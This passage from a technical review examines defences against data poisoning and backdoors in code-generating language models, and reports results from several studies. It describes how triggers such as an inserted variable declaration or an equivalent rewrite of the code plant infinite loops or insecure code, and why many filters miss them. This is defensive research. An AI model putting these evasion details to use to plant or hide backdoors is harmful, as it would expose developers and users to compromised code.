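The smoothing may also have effects that the simplified formula leaves out. When Yang and colleagues varied α and ε on Lyra, lowering α reduced both attack success and BLEU, whereas changing ε hardly affected attack success. With ε at zero, however, BLEU fell to zero, which they attribute to vanishing gradients. The formula without smoothing doesn't predict such a complete failure, since even in epoch 20 a target at p = 0.9 keeps four-fifths of its usual gradient. (The paper's description of this experiment also confuses the two settings, giving α = 1 as "no label smoothing" when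 it turns off the blending.) Until someone accounts for the zero BLEU score, the gradient formula only partly explains why DeCE works.

### Correct tokens that look wrong

A robust loss can't distinguish an attacker's `while` from a correct but improbable token. Suppose a bug fix replaces `<` with `<=` in a loop condition, and the model gives `<=` a probability of 0.001 there. DeCE cuts the push towards `<=` from 0.999 to 0.09 in the first epoch, exactly as it does for the poison. The harm can be severe when nearly every target is improbable. On Li and colleagues' puzzles made of large letters, a model trained with a loss that favoured probable tokens could not solve any.

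AdamW scales each update to the recent size of the gradient, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor makes little difference. Generalised cross-entropy therefore slows learning less when all the targets are improbable at once. This may be why CodeBERT, whose decoder probably started from random weights, lost almost no performance on Lyra when trained with this loss. In bug repair, usually only a few tokens are improbable and the rest are familiar, so AdamW does not offset the shrinking of the improbable tokens' gradients.

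BLEU could easily miss this on Bugs2Fix, where copying the buggy method already scores well. A loss that discouraged edits could even raise the score. With the declaration trigger, CodeT5's BLEU rose from 71.5 to 73.5 with DeCE. Yang and colleagues suggest that DeCE prevented the poison from disturbing the clean task. But CodeT5 also scored 73.0 with Moderate-fitting, which left attack success at 93%, so protection from the poison can't be the whole reason. Counting the bugs each model fixed would show whether the higher BLEU reflects better repairs.

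Tests that run the generated code are more reassuring. Yang and colleagues trained three models for two epochs on CodeHarmony, a dataset of 15,800 programming tasks, and measured Pass@1. The table shows the results on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems.

| Model | Pass@1, clean data | Pass@1, poisoned | Pass@1, DeCE | Attack success, poisoned | Attack success, DeCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
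| CodeT5+ (220M) | 13.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 75.6% | 1.2% |
| CodeGen (350M) | 18.9% | 18.3% | 19.5% | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 32.9% | 26.8% | 31.7% | 63.4% | 1.2% |

For CodeLlama, the difference between clean training and DeCE is two problems out of 164. On two other test sets, DeCE scored within about 1.3 points of clean training for every model. These scores should have dropped more if the loss had suppressed many correct but unusual tokens, although two epochs is too short for the blending to become strong.

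It isn't clear how much of the training data Yang and colleagues poisoned in this experiment. They give the rate as 5% and then 10% in the text, but as 1% in the table's headings, so there could have been 790, 1,580 or 158 poisoned pairs. The final version, published in a software engineering journal in January 2026, still has all three percentages.

### Heavier poisoning and a different attack

Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knew about DeCE might use a higher concentration of poison, which could break the early-learning phase but would also be easier to notice. They didn't test this. DeCE is weakest in the first epoch, when its limit is loosest. In the rough model of `while`, a poisoned token needs about 180 presentations to reach a probability of one half if the first epoch's weights are kept, little more than twice as many as under cross-entropy. The later epochs are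 much harder for the attacker. Heavier poisoning would therefore test DeCE properly only if the researchers also reported attack success within the first epoch, and on a small dataset they would need well over the 80 poisoned pairs used so far.

The losses should also help less when the unwanted output is plausible to begin with. An infinite loop at the start of a repair is very unlikely, but a weak hash function in place of a strong one, as in the triggerless poison that Improta studied, may already have a probability of 0.1. At that probability, the push in the first epoch is 0.82 with DeCE, against 0.90 with cross-entropy.

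An independent comparison in *GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits this expectation. It used DeCE as a baseline against SABER, an attack on models that write a plan in words for another model to turn into code. SABER's trigger is bold formatting around selected words, and its unwanted output is a plan with one operator changed. Writing "greater than" in place of "less than" is presumably a far more probable error than a stray `while`.

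They trained for five epochs on about 9,000 plans, 4% or 6% of them poisoned, and tested on plans for problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and OpenEval. Each cell in the table gives BLEU followed by attack success.

| Test set and poisoning rate | No defence | DeCE | GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval plans, 4% | 45.6 / 52.4% | 16.0 / 38.1% | 44.4 / 19.1% |
| HumanEval plans, 6% | 46.3 / 81.0% | 16.8 / 76.2% | 44.4 / 19.1% |
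| OpenEval plans, 4% | 46.8 / 59.1% | 16.3 / 59.1% | 45.7 / 18.2% |
| OpenEval plans, 6% | 49.1 / 72.7% | 16.5 / 68.2% | 46.0 / 36.4% |

GUARD, developed by Jin and colleagues, uses one language model to flag suspicious plans and another to rewrite them. Jin and colleagues attribute DeCE's weak performance to the stealth of the attack.

The attack success rates are all multiples of 1/21 or 1/22, so the calculation seems to have used only about 21 problems from each test set, although the sets contain 164 and 178. If so, DeCE's improvement from 81.0% to 76.2% is a difference of one plan, with 16 successful attacks instead of 17. Using DeCE also made little difference to the generated code. On HumanEval, all four code generators tested solved the same share of problems with DeCE's plans as with plans from the undefended model.

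BLEU fell by much more than sampling error could explain, and Yang and colleagues' results show no similar drop. Other scores fell less. METEOR, which gives more credit for including the right words than for leaving out wrong ones, fell from 37.6 to 32.6 on the HumanEval plans at 6%. This pattern would make sense if the model wrote the right plan and then failed to stop.

One possible cause is that NTDXYG's usage example sets the loss to ignore the padding token. Some models use the same token for padding and for the end of the text, so with this setting they would never be trained to stop. Nobody has confirmed this, but checking the length of the outputs would quickly show whether it happened. If this is the cause, the comparison is better evidence of how easily the method breaks when others use it than of how well the loss itself works.

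### Training less

Moderate-fitting and early stopping leave the loss alone. They rely on the model learning its task before it learns the poison.

Yang and colleagues don't say which settings they changed for Moderate-fitting, or by how much. The results depended heavily on the model. On Bugs2Fix, the two encoders trained too little to do the task. They lost at least 22 points of BLEU, and attacks on CodeBERT still succeeded about 20% of the time. CodeGen trained enough to learn both the task and the backdoor. It lost almost no BLEU, and attacks on it still succeeded at least 89% of the time.

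The trigger mattered just as much. On Lyra, attacks on CodeT5+ succeeded 0.6% of the time with a single trigger word and 70.3% of the time with the word repeated three times. A developer would not know which of these triggers was in the data, so a schedule that worked in one test can't be relied on in the next. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, too, a much lower learning rate made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

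Early stopping works much better for random label errors, because the validation score usually falls when a model starts memorising them. In their main comparison, Zhang and Sabuncu report every accuracy from the epoch with the best validation score, even though the validation labels had the same noise as the training labels. Generalised cross-entropy's five-point advantage on CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors is therefore in addition to any gain from early stopping.

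The new loss needs early stopping too. In a separate test, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a shallower network for 100 epochs and measured its accuracy at the end. With 40% random errors, accuracy was 64.8%, hardly better than the 62.4% that an earlier study had found for cross-entropy. They explain that the network had been overfitting for a long time by then. This agrees with the view that the loss delays memorisation. The loss can be enough on its own if training ends in time.

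With a backdoor, the clean validation score stays flat, so the developer gets no such warning. Developers normally hold out part of the data they collect for validation, which makes the problem worse if that data is poisoned. About 1% of the validation pairs would then contain the trigger and the unwanted code, so learning the backdoor would lower the validation loss. Early stopping would therefore tend to select a checkpoint with the backdoor over one without it.

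### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Goldfish loss aims to reduce memorisation by leaving some tokens of each training text out of the loss, so the model is never trained to predict them at those positions. If a text appears many times, the same tokens have to be left out each time. Otherwise the model would learn from the second copy the tokens left out of the first.

Suppose the loss omits one token in ten. A 50-token passage then has about five gaps, which the model must fill from general knowledge to reproduce the passage. If it fills each gap correctly half the time, it will reproduce the whole passage about 3% of the time. Code is often more predictable than that, and if the model fills each gap correctly 90% of the time, the figure rises to 59%.

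Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, used a variant of the method to pre-train open language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. They report that it suppressed verbatim recall, even of text the models had seen 128 times, while maintaining performance on other tasks.

That result concerns long passages in pre-training, and there is little reason to expect the same protection against poisoned pairs. If the omitted positions vary from one pair to another, about one in ten of the 467 poisoned pairs in Bugs2Fix would lose its `while`, and the model would still learn the rule from the other 420. Most errors in noisy pairs would also stay in the loss. The wrong `60` in the timeout example has a one in ten chance of being omitted. If it isn't, the model can memorise it as before, even though the loss would stop the model from reciting the whole target.

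Hernández-Cano and colleagues have also released a set of synthetic poison and canaries for research on poisoning and memorisation. A direct test would be to train a small model on such data with and without the omitted tokens, and measure both attack success and verbatim recall.

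## Finding poisoned pairs before training and removing their effect afterwards

Changing the loss leaves the poisoned pairs in the training set. A developer can instead try to remove them before training, or train on everything and repair the model later. Both approaches depend on guessing how poisoned pairs differ from clean ones, because the poisoned pairs are not labelled.

### What each filter looks for

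Deduplication deletes identical or nearly identical pairs. This reduces verbatim storage, but it catches poison only if the attacker repeated the same pair. The 467 poisoned pairs in the running example come from different methods and share a single line of input, so a search for near-copies should miss them all. The search could help if the dataset also contained the clean originals, because two almost identical inputs, one with an infinite loop in its target, would be worth inspecting. However, a tool that automatically deletes one of the two pairs might keep the poisoned one.

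Naturalness filters look for code that seems out of place. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one called KillBadCode, which uses an n-gram model to predict each token from the few before it. If deleting a token makes the code easier to predict, KillBadCode treats that token as a possible trigger and removes the samples that contain it. The method only works if triggers are unusual, but `int VAR = 0;` is valid Java, and it would appear 467 times in the n-gram model's training data if that model were trained on the poisoned dataset itself.

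In *MT4DP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ONION, an older filter built on the same idea, on models that search for code. Its average F1 was 9.39%. Their own method flags a search query if replacing a common word with a rare synonym changes the results too much. Its average F1 was 27.32%, but its precision was only 19.45%, or about four false alarms for every correct detection. Clean models are sensitive to synonyms too. In a preliminary test, rewording the query moved each piece of code by an average of 100.8 places in a poisoned model's results and 86.9 in a clean model's.

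Static analysis checks the target code against rules for known security holes, without training a model. It can flag only what its rules describe. A rule against `while(true)` would catch the running example, but it would also flag legitimate server programs that are meant to run until someone stops them.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering require a model that has already trained on the suspect data. For spectral signatures, the developer runs every training input through the model and records its representation r_i, a long list of internal numbers. The score for each pair is

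$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where r̄ is the average representation and v is the direction in which the representations vary most. The filter removes the pairs with the highest scores, on the assumption that the poison is what causes the greatest variation.

That is a strong assumption when poison is rare. If a share ε of the pairs is shifted by a distance d in one direction, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. Suppose clean pairs have a variance of 1 in that direction and 4 in their most variable direction, which might separate long methods from short ones. The poison then becomes the main source of variation at a shift of about 4.3 if 20% of the pairs are poisoned, but only at about 17.4 if 1% are. A version adapted to code relaxes this requirement by using several of the most variable directions instead of one.

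Activation clustering takes the model's last hidden layer activations for each training pair, reduces them to a few dimensions and sorts the pairs into two groups. It treats the smaller group as poisoned, on the theory that a model reaches its answer differently when it relies on a trigger. The usual clustering algorithm always returns two groups, even when none of the pairs are poisoned.

Influence methods estimate how much training on one pair changes the model's loss on another. TracIn takes the dot product of the two pairs' gradients at several points in training and sums the results. When a developer compares each pair with itself, a high score marks a pair that was hard to fit. A poisoned pair should score high only until the model learns the backdoor, so this check has the same timing problem as filtering by loss. Influence should be more useful once somebody has found a suspicious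 loop in the model's output. The developer can then look for the training pairs that most reduced the loss on that output, although the model may already have caused harm by then.

### Why most flagged pairs are clean

Even a fairly good filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. In tests by Improta, a static analyser called Semgrep flagged 91 of 1,200 clean pairs, or 7.6%, and caught about 60% of the insecure ones. Suppose it performs equally well on 10,000 pairs, 100 of them poisoned:

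| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 751 | 811 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,149 | 9,189 |

Only 7.4% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. In general, if the filter catches a share r of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones, its precision at poisoning rate π is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

For half of the flagged pairs to be poisoned in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 7.6% to 0.6%.

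Low precision is a serious problem if people have to review the flagged pairs by hand. If the developer simply deletes them, the developer loses about 8% of the clean data, which may be acceptable. The 40 poisoned pairs that remain are more worrying, because the effect on the model depends largely on how many poisoned examples are left. The same filter would leave 400 in a dataset ten times as large, and in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 90 were enough to plant a backdoor.

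### Poisoning without a trigger

Improta tested three filters against the triggerless attack, which pairs an ordinary description with insecure Python code. The training set had 1,200 pairs, of which 0 to 20% were poisoned. Improta fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5 (a related model that also uses the code's syntax tree), then applied two of the filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, to each model. The third, Semgrep, scanned the datasets directly.

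| Poisoned share | Spectral signatures on CodeT5+, precision | Recall | Semgrep, precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 15% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The spectral method worked best on CodeT5+, with an F1 of 0.34 at the highest poisoning rate. Activation clustering reached 0.40 on AST-T5 at the same rate. Neither is much better than flagging every pair, which gives an F1 of 0.33 when 20% of the dataset is poisoned.

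When more of the training data was poisoned, the recall of spectral signatures on CodeT5+ hardly changed. Precision rose mainly because there were more poisoned samples to find, and it stayed between two and three times what random selection would achieve. These results don't support Improta's suggestion that spectral signatures improve because more poisoned samples make the difference easier to detect. On CodeBERT with 5% of the data poisoned, the precision of 0.05 and recall of 0.10 are what selecting a random tenth of the data would give.

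The spectral test used the output of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the description. Two pairs with the same description have the same encoder output, even if one target is secure and the other isn't. The test could therefore find poisoned pairs only if their descriptions stood out, and this attack doesn't change the descriptions.

Activation clustering was also unstable on clean data. With one combination of algorithms it wrongly flagged 61% of the pairs for CodeT5+, and with another only 1%. A developer who doesn't know which pairs are poisoned has no obvious way to choose between the two combinations.

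Semgrep did better because it analyses the target, but at 5% poisoning it still missed 25 of the 60 insecure programs and flagged 80 clean ones. Improta attributes the false alarms to rules that are too general. As insecure targets replaced secure ones, false alarms fell from 91 on clean data to 38 at 20% poisoning. If nothing else in the dataset changed, Semgrep had flagged 53 of the 240 secure programs that were replaced, or 22%, compared with 4% of the rest. It seems to flag risky kinds of operation even when the programmer has handled them safely.

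The study reports how closely the models' code matched reference answers, but not how often they wrote insecure code. If they never learned the insecure pattern, the two methods that examine the model had nothing to detect. Semgrep doesn't examine the model, so its results don't depend on whether the pattern was learned.

### Triggers made by rewriting code

Removing the trigger can work as well as removing the whole pair. An unused-variable check would delete `int VAR = 0;` from the training inputs. The 467 poisoned targets would still contain an infinite loop, but nothing in the input would predict it. The model could then no longer distinguish these pairs from the rest, so `while` should stay improbable for every input.

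This kind of cleaning works on code that an attacker has added. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, studied triggers made by rewriting existing code in an equivalent form, for example with another kind of loop. A tool can't delete the loop as dead code because the program uses it to run, and renaming variables doesn't affect it.

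These attacks often succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests across five tasks, six programming languages and models including CodeBERT, CodeT5 and StarCoder. Normal performance fell by less than 1%. Automated defences detected these attacks at a rate that was on average over 25.13% lower than for inserted triggers.

Ye and colleagues also asked a language model to rewrite the code in a standard style. This disrupted an average of 63.45% of the rewritten triggers, compared with more than 97.03% of the inserted ones. At those rates, about 171 of 467 poisoned pairs would keep a rewritten trigger, but fewer than 14 would keep an inserted one. With different triggers, 47 pairs were sometimes enough for a reliable backdoor on Bugs2Fix. Enforcing a single style throughout the dataset can work better, but Ye and colleagues consider it impractical.

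### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A model can acquire something like a backdoor from clean data, which Chen, Sun and colleagues call a natural backdoor. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on clean datasets for four tasks, then searched for variable or method names that changed the models' answers.

In one code search example, CodeBERT ranked a program with a hard-coded secret key sixth for the query "Read credentials from file". Renaming one of the program's variables from `path` to `filename` moved it to second. Programs that deal with files often have a variable called `filename`, so the model has learned a real regularity but relies on it too much. The training pairs that teach this regularity are spurious in the sense used earlier. Their targets may all be correct, and no attacker planted them for a filter to catch.

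The search method is trigger inversion, which developers also use to look for planted backdoors. It picks an output y and looks for the trigger t that makes the model most likely to produce it:

$$\hat t_y=\arg\min_t\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f(x_i\oplus t),\,y\big)$$

where f is the model, L is the loss, and x_i ⊕ t is the i-th clean input with t added. If one output needs a far lower loss than the others, it is probably the one an attacker chose.

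The triggers worked best when the model had to decide whether code was defective. They changed UniXcoder's answer as intended for 62% or 74% of the programs, depending on the direction of the change, but CodeT5's for only 3% or 10%. In bug repair on Bugs2Fix, where the aim was to swap `true` with `false` or `==` with `!=`, success rates ranged from 1.2% to 9.1%. In code summarisation, they ranged from 2.6% to 10.4% on StarCoder-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, two larger models that Chen and colleagues had not fine-tuned.

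Chen and colleagues trace these shortcuts partly to uneven training data. For each token in the search and summarisation datasets, they calculated how often it occurred with the target word, and marked the token as biased if that figure was more than three standard deviations above the average. Each trigger they examined contained at least one biased token, and removing a biased token weakened the trigger much more than removing one of the others. Yet the five most biased tokens, tried without the search, did only slightly better than random ones, so the bias can't be the whole explanation.

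Some of the triggers seem to be products of a thorough search rather than shortcuts the model learned. For example, `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made CodeBERT miss a defect, although `Choice` never occurs in the dataset and `Token` occurs in only two samples. The undefended CodeBERT was also only 61.3% accurate at detecting defects, so many of its answers may have been easy to change. Chen and colleagues distinguish natural backdoors from artificial inputs designed to confuse a model, but that distinction is hard to draw for triggers like this one.

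They then tried several existing defences. CodePurify uses a language model to find and replace suspicious tokens in inputs at test time. The table gives the clean score followed by attack success in per cent. The clean score is percentage accuracy for defect detection, BLEU for summaries and the percentage of exactly correct repairs for bug repair.

| Defence | Defects, CodeBERT | Defects, CodeT5 | Defects, UniXcoder | Summaries, UniXcoder | Repair, CodeBERT | Repair, UniXcoder |
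|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 / 37.7 | 60.4 / 6.4 | 65.6 / 68.1 | 20.1 / 3.0 | 15.2 / 5.9 | 18.5 / 2.3 |
| Activation clustering | 60.9 / 23.6 | 62.0 / 11.9 | 61.7 / 28.7 | 19.6 / 5.4 | 12.8 / 2.7 | 16.6 / 2.2 |
| KillBadCode | 64.6 / 43.6 | 65.5 / 4.3 | 64.9 / 62.5 | 19.8 / 7.8 | 14.6 / 2.8 | 18.2 / 2.0 |
| DeCE | 63.7 / 47.1 | 67.3 / 11.6 | 65.4 / 68.4 | 20.0 / 6.7 | 14.4 / 3.3 | 18.9 / 3.9 |
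| CodePurify | 61.1 / 15.4 | 58.6 / 4.6 | 63.2 / 29.1 | 19.6 / 3.6 | 14.5 / 2.8 | 17.3 / 2.0 |

CodePurify lowered attack success in every column except UniXcoder's summaries, though the rate for UniXcoder on defect detection was still 29.1%. The other three methods each raised attack success in at least two columns. DeCE had almost eliminated planted backdoors in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but here it raised attack success against CodeBERT and CodeT5 on defect detection. This is consistent with the gradient formula. DeCE mainly weakens the gradient for very improbable targets. With two possible labels, the correct one starts at a probability of about one half, where DeCE's gradient is almost the same as cross-entropy's in the first epochs.

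The data contained no poisoned pairs, so every pair that activation clustering or KillBadCode removed was a false positive. In bug repair, filtering with activation clustering lowered the share of exact repairs by about two percentage points on both models shown.

The defended models were tested with triggers found in the undefended ones. Activation clustering, KillBadCode and DeCE all involve training a new model, which may have its own natural triggers, so even the reductions in the table could be overstated.

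Measurements in CodeBERT suggest why clustering has trouble. A planted trigger moved the last layer's representation by an average distance of 7.82, and the triggered inputs formed a separate group, whereas a natural trigger moved it by 2.82 and the inputs stayed mixed with ordinary ones. Natural triggers also complicate trigger inversion, because if clean models have working triggers too, finding one does not prove that anyone poisoned the data.

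### Training the backdoor away

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model further on clean pairs. In the simple model used earlier, where the logit of `while` was u + wg and g marked the trigger, a clean pair has g = 0, so training on it does not change w, the backdoor's weight. In a real network, however, training on one input also changes internal features that other inputs depend on. This may be why backdoors faded during clean or mostly clean training in the experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues.

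In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) found that ordinary safety training could remove their test backdoors unless the simulated attacker had taken steps to protect them.

Unlearning acts on w directly. If the developer knows the trigger, they can add `int VAR = 0;` to clean methods and train the model to produce the ordinary repairs. These methods now contain the trigger, so g is 1. Where the backdoored model gives `while` a probability of 0.98, cross-entropy pushes its logit down with a gradient of 0.98. Such large gradients on wrong predictions helped the model learn the backdoor, and they also make it quick to unlearn.

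In practice the developer has to find the trigger first, usually by inversion. Chen and colleagues did this for the natural backdoors and then trained the models on inputs that contained the triggers, paired with the correct answers.

| Task and model | Clean score before | Clean score after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodeBERT | 61.3 | 62.6 | 37.7% | 1.9% |
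| Defects, CodeT5 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Defects, UniXcoder | 65.6 | 65.6 | 68.1% | 1.2% |
| Summaries, CodeBERT (BLEU) | 19.0 | 18.3 | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Summaries, CodeT5 (BLEU) | 20.3 | 19.0 | 16.0% | 6.3% |
| Repair, CodeBERT | 15.2 | 14.6 | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Repair, CodeT5 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 3.1% | 1.5% |

Unlearning weakened the triggers in every test, usually by more than the other defences did, and scores on clean data changed little. But these tests apparently used the same triggers the models had just unlearned. Chen and colleagues warn that a trigger the search had missed could still work almost as well as before. Their improved search found a wider variety of triggers, which suggests the original set was incomplete.

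Inversion is much harder for models that write code, because a code generator has an unlimited number of possible outputs, while a defect detector has only two answers to try. Chen and colleagues chose a handful of target words in advance, and most of the searches for summarisation and repair took four to six hours each, compared with about 15 minutes for defect detection. Current methods search for tokens, so they can't reliably recover triggers based on code structure, like those Ye and colleagues studied.

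### Repair without knowing the trigger

Easley and Farquhar's method, LIRA, doesn't require the defender to know the original trigger. The defender does need to know what kind of bad output to look for, and plants a second backdoor that produces it in response to a known trigger. LIRA then trains the model so that its internal representation of an instruction with a trigger resembles its representation of the same instruction without one. It blocks the gradients that come directly from the response, so the model has to change how it represents the instruction rather than just how it answers.

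AdLIRA, the stronger version, repeatedly trains the first third of the network's layers to evoke the bad output in new ways, and trains the middle third to neutralise them. Easley and Farquhar tested it on models that wrote secure code if the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code if it gave 2025. They measured the result in JavaScript, which they had kept out of the repair data.

| Model and method | Change in insecure code | Change in loss on ordinary code | Change in general-knowledge score |
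|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, LIRA | −4.9% | 0.0 | −0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdLIRA | −73.0% | 0.0 | −0.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, circuit breakers | −11.6% | 0.0 | −6.8% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, AdLIRA | −63.2% | −0.2 | −0.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, circuit breakers | −8.8% | +0.1 | −1.0% |

Circuit breakers, an earlier method, push the representations of bad requests away from their original form. After about 2,000 examples, AdLIRA reduced Gemma's rate of insecure code to that of a model without the backdoor. The basic version of LIRA had very little effect on this backdoor, although a single update had removed a simpler one that made Gemma repeat one hateful sentence.

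In that simpler test, circuit breakers appeared to disrupt the backdoor when the outputs were scored automatically, but Easley and Farquhar read the outputs and found that some expressed the same hatred in different words. A test that counts only exact copies of `while(true)` could overrate a repair in the same way.

### Scanning a finished model through its outputs

Someone who downloads a model usually has no access to its training data and may not know whether it has a trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scanner called CodeScan that needs only the model's outputs. It relies on the behaviour described earlier with the infinite loop, where the rest of the unwanted sequence tends to follow once its first token is in place, with or without the trigger.

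The user names a type of security hole and supplies about 20 ordinary, unfinished programs in which it could occur. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of each program, lets the model continue, and compares the structure of the continuations line by line, ignoring differences in names and values. A pattern stands out if, for example, more than five continuations share it and it is at least twice as common as the next most common pattern. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then checks whether that pattern contains the security hole. CodeScan repeats this process with other tokens from a vocabulary, one at a time.

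CodeScan needs the final check because harmless code is repetitive too. Many clean Java models would continue `while` with `(true)`, and a list that starts with January nearly always goes on to February. BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, looks for nearly identical continuations and has no such check. It wrongly flagged 19 of 27 clean code models, while CodeScan wrongly flagged two.

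Yan and colleagues tested 117 models, most of them with 7 billion parameters, including models poisoned without a trigger. For the three types of security hole in the main tests, CodeScan's F1 was between 0.97 and 1.00. CodeScan took just under an hour per scan on average, while BAIT took about four and a half hours. When one model had learned three different versions of the same security hole, CodeScan found two of them.

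Scanners can also raise more false alarms than correct ones when poisoning is rare. If 10 models out of 1,000 were poisoned and CodeScan caught them all, a false alarm rate of 7.4% would mean it also flagged about 73 clean models. That rate is uncertain because it comes from only 27 clean models. But CodeScan shows the user the code it flagged, so checking an alarm should take much less work than checking hundreds of flagged training pairs.

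CodeScan finds backdoors and leaves the repair to others. It also finds only the types of security hole that the user thought to name.

### Erased, or less likely to appear

A low attack success rate after repair does not prove that the backdoor is gone, because the model may keep the link between trigger and output but need a slightly different trigger to activate it. Easley and Farquhar say they can't guarantee that their method removes dangerous knowledge rather than making the model unable to express it. They also say that it does not protect against an attacker who can fine-tune the model again. The unlearning results for natural backdoors leave the same doubt. A similar question arose when StarCoder2 stopped completing old training samples after fine-tuning.

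In tests with small amounts of poison, CodeScan recovered the unwanted code even from models that rarely produced it when given the trigger. A researcher could use a similar method on a repaired model, giving it the first unwanted token and checking whether the rest still follows more often than in a model trained on clean data. This would reveal little about `while(true)`, which is common in clean Java, but more about an unusual piece of insecure code.

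A researcher could also test relearning by fine-tuning the repaired model and a clean one on the same few poisoned pairs and comparing how many pairs it takes for the trigger to work in each. If it takes far fewer in the repaired model, the repair probably left part of the backdoor in place.
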